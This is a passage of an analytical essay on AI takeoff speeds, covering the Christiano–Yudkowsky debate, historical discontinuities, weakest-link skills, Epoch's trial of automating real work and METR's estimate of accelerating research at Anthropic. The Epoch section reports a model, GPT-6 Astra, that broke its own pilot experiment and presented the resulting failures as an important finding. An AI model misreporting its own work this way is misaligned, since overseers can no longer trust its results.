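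Another possible explanation for human success is language, which lets people pass on what they learn, so a group can know far more than any member could discover alone. Hanson treats this as a one-time gain from culture. If he is right, AI may already have had much of the equivalent gain, since language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written down.

### Money and crowds

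Christiano expects AI progress to be fast as well as smooth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that his version of a continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. His case for smoothness rests mainly on investment. If few people are working on a problem, a large team can arrive and make several easy improvements at once. But when many well-funded teams compete, they make the easy improvements as soon as they appear, so each new record is only a little better than the last.

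Go was a neglected problem by this standard. In a second conversation a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to agree on how big the jump had been. By DeepMind's ratings, its best system was about 3,200 Elo points above the leading program of 2012, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for inflated ratings from self-play, he settled on an estimate that Go programs were roughly ten years ahead of schedule. This is far more than the three and a half years we get using amateur ranks and AlphaGo Master, partly because Elo gaps widen near the top and partly because AlphaGo Zero was stronger still.

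Christiano could accept such a large jump because he thought there had been "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind. Individual programmers had built the leading Go programs until a large company's laboratory took over. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

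Yudkowsky objects that a well-funded field can still contain neglected approaches. Companies were spending billions on software in 2015, but AlphaGo had no rival project with about fifteen people and as much computing power. Even if the field of AI was spending trillions, somebody might spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach to general AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. This is a real problem for Christiano's argument, because whether a field counts as neglected depends on how broadly we define it, and after a surprise we can always define it narrowly enough to make it look neglected.

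Christiano answers that an idea useful for general problem-solving would also help with the many things people already do with machine learning, so it is unlikely to stay in a niche for long. Reasoning models are probably the best test of this claim so far. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, when the field was already spending heavily. By January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had a higher ECI than o1-mini. The idea was valuable, but OpenAI's exclusive lead lasted only about four months.

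Yudkowsky asked Christiano which digital currency had contained nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano asked for technologies other than nuclear weapons that had gone almost at once from very little effect to an enormous one. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aeroplane, since their earlier prototypes weren't just 80% slower versions of it. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that investment grew as they improved.

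AI Impacts considers a general form of the aeroplane argument. A new kind of machine often starts high on some measure, as the first aeroplane did on width, at 40 feet. But if the measure is important, people have usually been pursuing the same goal by other means. A machine that suddenly transformed the economy should also cause a jump in an older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Historical evidence can partly settle whether important measures do jump like this.

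### Ten abrupt events

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have made sudden progress, then chose measures for which they could find historical data. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, as in the Go comparison.

The 38 trends they examined contained 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were worth a century or more. Many of these were in short or erratic records. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that was also a clear break from the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including an Egyptian pyramid, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, and the first intercontinental missile. Some of them look much less impressive on another measure or against another trend:

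| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Another way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a 140-character message | about 2,100 | ships were still faster for messages over 1,400 words |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | weight of the ship | about 400 | 11 to 13 years if ship sizes were already growing ever faster |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | no clear gain in explosive power per dollar |

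The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on the route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to cross was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, if it had had the range, would have been only six years ahead of ships. Anyone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, even though it couldn't be predicted from earlier Atlantic crossing records.

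The survey gives Christiano some support. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. We would expect this if effort makes progress smoother, though Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question and didn't test it directly. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for both sides. The United States developed them during a world war, when it was spending heavily on weapons of every kind, but the Manhattan Project was probably also a sharp increase in spending on explosives research.

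Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in growth rate. About 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern resembles AI in 2024, when a modest jump from reasoning models came with a faster trend.

### What the survey can tell us about AI

Besides favouring trends that looked abrupt, the survey relied on patchy data. Two early improvements to cotton gins appear to represent over a thousand years of progress each, but records of the machines in between may simply be missing. Four of the ten big events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the ten are not all independent. Grace nevertheless expects the list to be roughly right, and would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

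Nuño Sempere roughly estimates that 8% of the 50 technologies on his separate list would pass a similarly strict test, which also suggests that such jumps are uncommon but do happen.

Turning this survey into a forecast for AI is difficult, partly because the result depends heavily on whether we count jumps per year or per record. AI Impacts found 0.001 clear, century-sized jumps per trend per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a given trend over a decade. It also found that 1.4% of new records were such jumps. AI models set about four records a year in Epoch AI's general index between 2021 and 2025, so at 1.4% per record the chance over a decade would be about 43%. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the historical records often came decades apart, which left more room for a large jump between them.

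AI Impacts' thresholds also suit slow technologies better than fast ones. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points, about three times the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. A two-year jump would fall below the survey's threshold, but it would add 28 points. At about 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, that would multiply the horizon by nearly fifty. A model that could complete half of 12-hour tasks would be replaced by one that could complete half of tasks taking more than three working months. A jump can therefore be small by historical standards and still leave people very little time to prepare.

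AI Impacts also considered whether AlphaZero should make us expect jumps elsewhere in AI. The jump, if there was one, was in playing several games with the same system, and the researchers hadn't established that anyone had previously worked hard on that. It was also a single result in one of many areas of AI research. One jump slightly raises the estimate of how often jumps happen in AI, but gives no reason to expect one in any other particular area. The researchers said they would take the argument more seriously if they found a jump of at least ten years' progress on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

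Go itself would just about qualify by Christiano's estimate of ten years, since programmers had worked on it for decades, but it would fall well short by the estimate from amateur ranks.

A sudden gain at Go could imply a sudden gain in general competence if Go and most other mental tasks needed the same few operations. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. It found the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large discontinuities. To accept the argument, the researchers would need reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

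### The Olympiad bet

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted extraordinary events at the end and almost nothing unusual before then. Yudkowsky thought his view mostly agreed with simple extrapolation until some late threshold. They spent hours looking for a disagreement about nearer-term events and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, who attempt six very hard problems over two days.

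In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the contestants. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had achieved a gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Wei also said that the method wasn't specific to the task. The online prediction market on the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's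 confirmation.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should double the odds of trusting his judgement over Christiano's. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 3 to 1 would now favour him by 3 to 2. Christiano had given a 92% probability to no AI winning gold, and Yudkowsky 84%, so that outcome would have moved the same person only from 3 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. This calculation probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because neither man had thought about the question for long. Yudkowsky, too, had considered an AI gold unlikely.

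The bet is even weaker evidence about jumps. Christiano listed several things it wouldn't test, including whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He also had almost no trend to extrapolate. The bet would come out the same way whether an AI won gold after years of steady improvement or in one leap. An AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year before the gold result.

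Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on, and less on gradual increases in model size. That is a bigger change than the bet alone would justify for an outsider, and it reflects how much the result would surprise someone with his view of AI.

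### Which premises have held up since 2021

Yudkowsky's claim that a few general methods can replace a lot of specialised work looks stronger than it did in 2021. The Olympiad result is one example, since mathematicians and programmers had previously built dedicated systems for proving theorems. But the methods have worked best where software can check the answers, as we would expect from Go, which is a closed world. Progress showed no acceleration on WeirdML, whose conditions developers hadn't trained for.

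Yudkowsky's expectation that deep general ability would arrive abruptly has become harder to defend. In a discussion with Christiano, he considered GPT-3 broad but shallow, and less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He thought that something deeper might be missing and that developers could come across it suddenly. Language models have since gone from getting some three-digit sums wrong to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the pooled indexes show no single step that accounts for most of that gain. This also weakens the argument from human evolution, which in 2021 was the only process known to have produced anything like general intelligence and seemed to have done so abruptly. Training language models is a second process that has come a long way towards general intelligence, and it has done so gradually.

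Hanson's estimate that human-level AI could take centuries at past rates now looks far too long, and his picture of separate components for separate fields also looks wrong. His doubt that one team could leave the others behind has held up better. Claude Mythos Preview, the most striking leap by a single company, was only about three months ahead of the general frontier, based on a rough conversion of its lead into time.

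Christiano was right that investment would grow enormously, and general ability has risen without a jump of the size he saw in Go. That fits his theory, but we can't compare it with a case where the same technology developed with little investment. He was still surprised by how early the Olympiad result came, which shows that smooth progress can be much faster than expected.

A large step is still possible. In Epoch AI's trial of real work, even the best models fell short of the standard for an employee. If they fail for many unrelated reasons, developers will probably have to fix them one at a time. But a single advance could remove most of the failures at once if they come from one missing skill, such as noticing when their own work is wrong. Researchers can't tell which is the case from a pass-or-fail trial, but they could from a detailed record of why models fail at ordinary jobs.

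## How general competence could turn into a fast or slow takeoff

Even if average ability keeps rising smoothly, the world could change abruptly in two ways. AI systems might improve for years while one missing skill keeps them out of most jobs, and then acquire that skill. Or they might become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement at everything else.

### The last missing skill

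An AI fails a weakest-link task if it lacks any one of the skills the task needs. Suppose an office job needs ten skills, and an AI assistant is 95% reliable at nine of them but only 20% reliable at the tenth, noticing when a supplier has sent the wrong order. If its failures are independent, it does the job correctly about 13% of the time (0.95<sup>9</sup> × 0.20). When the tenth skill also reaches 95%, the assistant's average reliability rises only from 87.5% to 95%, but its success rate on the job rises to about 60%.

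The effect of improving the tenth skill from 20% to 95% depends on how good the other nine already are:

| Reliability of the other nine skills | Average skill, before and after | Success on the whole job, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% → 63.5% | 0.2% → 1% |
| 80% | 74% → 81.5% | 3% → 13% |
| 95% | 87.5% → 95% | 13% → 60% |
| 99% | 91.1% → 98.6% | 18% → 87% |

The average rises by 7.5 points in every row, but an assistant with nine mediocre skills barely improves at the job itself. Years of steady progress on the other skills can therefore make the last skill far more valuable than it would have been earlier.

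Even when success on a job is the product of ten skills, it jumps only if the last skill improves quickly. With the other nine fixed, success is proportional to the tenth, so if that skill took fifteen years to climb from 20% to 95%, success would rise by about 3 points a year.

### People can fill the gaps

AI Impacts discusses a similar argument under the name "uneven skills". A system must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, so by then it will probably be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. Cyclists' safety could then jump when the cars became common.

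One reason to doubt that replacing people with AI would cause a sudden jump in progress is that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare. Another is that a new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. For example, self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation, because drivers already use computers to find their way.

In the office, an employee who is 95% reliable at checking deliveries could do that part and leave the rest to the assistant. Together they would already succeed 60% of the time, so quality wouldn't jump when the assistant learned to check deliveries too. The amount of work each employee can do could still rise sharply. If AI does a share *f* of the work and needs no supervision, each person can handle 1/(1 − *f*) times as many jobs, which is twice as many at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. At 100%, human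 time no longer limits the work. Having to check the AI's part would reduce these gains. If checking took a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, the tenfold gain at 90% would fall to fivefold.

People also can't use every advantage a machine has. AI Impacts notes that a driver can't combine a computer's speed with human steering. An office where somebody must approve every letter can send them only as fast as that person reads.

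An economy could automate most of its tasks and still depend completely on people for the rest. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that removing every human worker from a major sector has always cut its output to zero, however good its machines were. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines could first produce anything in a sector without people, even if output still collapsed.

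Jobs also differ in which skills AI still lacks to do them. If AI lacked the same skill for a hundred jobs like the one in the example, gaining that skill would raise the average success rate from 13% to 60%. If the jobs were split evenly among ten different missing skills, each new skill would add less than 5 points. AI Impacts similarly argues that when AI competes with people, there is no single level at which it starts to outcompete everyone, because workers vary in ability and the gap between person and machine varies by task.

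### Whether effort smooths out valuable thresholds

Gradual technical progress might also produce a sudden gain in value. In the "payoff thresholds" argument, boats improve a little at a time until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Gunmakers whose bullets travel at 100 metres per second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The first such gun would therefore be very expensive, so value for money would barely change even if bullet speed jumped. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

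The reply assumes that developers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. AI companies can see that customers want an assistant whose work needs no checking, but they may not know which skill is missing or how to train it. High prices may not last long either. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within about four months, and such competition would soon pass most of the gain on to customers.

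### Where models fail at real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, and the results give some idea of whether models lack one skill or many. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six leading models did on five categories of task, including graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

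A score of 65% doesn't mean models are about two-thirds of the way to doing the work alone, because some criteria are easier than others. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each.

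The failures were quite different from each other. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Training a model to suspect its own experimental set-up wouldn't obviously teach it to leave things off a chart, even though we could call both failures poor judgement.

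Models crossed the threshold on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the trial and now partly automates it, which is a very small case of gradual automation. Dropping tasks that models can do also holds down the average score, so later rounds could understate progress. Newer versions of both leaders took part in Hong's November trial, but no model met the employee standard.

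Across the October tasks, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that called for judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They might lack a single skill that open-ended work requires. Or the gap might only reflect that software can't easily check open-ended work, in which case developers could have to fix each kind of failure separately.

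Jobs also require people to get easy things right every time. Two assistants might each answer 97% of easy questions correctly, with the first always failing on the same 3% and the second failing at random. Over ten rounds of the same hundred questions, the first would get 97 of them right in all ten rounds, and the second about 74. An employee could learn which questions not to give the first assistant, but would have to check everything the second one did.

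### Feedback through AI research

Getting better at AI research could improve performance on other tasks in a way that getting better at Go doesn't, because improved training methods can raise a model's ability on many tasks at once. A fairly narrow system could therefore still speed up progress almost everywhere. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

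AI Impacts is sceptical that positive feedback loops would cause a fast takeoff, because such loops are common and very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It said it would find the argument stronger if quantitative models based on how the relevant factors now affect each other predicted very fast growth.

The feedback can begin before AI can do all the research, because people can supply the skills AI lacks while it speeds up the rest of the work. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

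### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published an assessment of how far this had gone at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

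METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
| Anthropic's capability index (AECI) | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
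| Models from all developers, pooled | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. The gain is spread over many models, so it is an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower pooled figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case much of its apparent acceleration was an illusion. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

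Public releases show less of a change than Anthropic's internal data. In September 2026, the best public ECI score was still on its earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest one step at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this reading, and adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa explains that METR dated models Anthropic never released by when most employees gained access to them. Progress inside a company can speed up well before public indexes show it.

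METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

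These conclusions are difficult to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Even people who saw this material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the published evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. The work that models failed at in Epoch's trial mostly lacked clear answers.

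Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup might be more than twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

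That threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

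If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the difference in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Models improve because developers use more training computation and because they find better methods, and the two growth rates add up. If better methods previously provided a share *s* of the growth and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

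$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

The factor is 3 when *s* is one half and 2.5 when *s* is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

New methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing. Making discoveries two to three times faster through labour alone would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

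The result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. A 2.5-fold speed-up takes about 6 times as much labour if the exponent on labour is 0.5, under 4 times as much if it is 0.7, and about 21 times as much if it is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. But METR's review of the February report found such surveys to be weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. An earlier outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was that engineers worked 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that AI progress as a whole was only about 1.15 times as fast.

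### Getting more from each experiment

Research can also speed up if AI systems get more from each experiment. Suppose a system chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as much computing power as the best human researcher. In Cotra's square-root model, this would raise the rate of discovery by about 41%. A 2.5-fold speed-up would then take about three times as much labour instead of six.

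In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own pilot experiment for a discovery, which suggests that people can't yet leave this work to models. A model that misjudges its own results would struggle with both office work and research, so the ability to judge them is one of the more plausible candidates for a missing skill that both require.

People can supply that skill for now, but relying on them limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the researchers' work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research labour would be ten times as productive, which is about the figure Cotra arrives at. To raise productivity much further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining tenth.

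### Whether the acceleration compounds

Better AI speeds up research, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. Let us say that progress is now twice as fast as before, so that a step worth two years at the old pace takes one year. After each step, the pace changes by a factor *q*, which combines the help from better AI with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The next five steps, worth ten years at the old pace, would then take:

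| Change of pace after each step (*q*) | Time for the next ten old-pace years |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years |

If *q* stayed below 1, the acceleration would fade even though AI kept contributing to research. If *q* stayed at 2, infinitely many steps would fit into two years, so something would eventually have to lower it. Neither case requires any single step to be a discontinuity.

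METR's estimate gives the rough pace of progress now, but not the value of *q*. A pace that has doubled once could hold steady, fade or keep doubling. To estimate *q*, researchers would have to measure several successive changes of pace on tests that remain hard enough to separate the best models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

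Forecasters disagree about the odds, though less than we might expect. In November 2026, Patel asked two of them how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Ege Erdil said about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | Capability indexes | Economy |
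|---|---|---|
| Smooth and slow | rise at a steady or gently changing rate | employers automate one task after another, and growth rises over decades |
| Smooth and fast | keep steepening, with each model only slightly ahead of the last | AI companies and research speed up first, and other sectors may lag far behind |
| Abrupt | one advance lifts most tasks years above trend, or indexes barely move while many jobs become automatable | many employers can automate similar work at once, limited mainly by how fast they can adopt it |

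In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. This view fits the smooth and slow outcome, which is possible even with very capable models if adoption is slow.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. If that number stayed close to one after AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work, takeoff would be slow, no matter how high AI scored on benchmarks.

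In a smooth and fast takeoff, AI companies' revenue growth would probably speed up early. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no single company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so much of the acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

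Research could also accelerate too quickly for the rest of the economy to respond. World output might then double in a single year without first having doubled over four years. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if no capability index had ever jumped.

An abrupt change caused by gaining the last missing skill could be just as hard to see in the indexes. In the office example, the average skill rose by 7.5 points while success on the job rose by 47. An index that averages separate skills would show an ordinary year's gain. Trials of whole jobs, like Epoch's, would be much more likely to reveal the change.

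### A jump in one consequential skill

A sudden gain on one sufficiently important task can matter a great deal without any jump in general competence. For example, if an AI suddenly got better at inventing training methods, a pooled index might barely move at first, but every other score could start to improve faster.

Computer security is another such skill. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability in this area, although its lead on general measures was modest. The argument that effort smooths out valuable thresholds gives little reassurance here, because it is about what buyers get for their money. The damage from an attack falls on other people, and the owners of vulnerable networks may not know that an attack has become possible. Attackers, like employees, can also fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so the system can be dangerous even if it can't carry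 out a whole attack alone.
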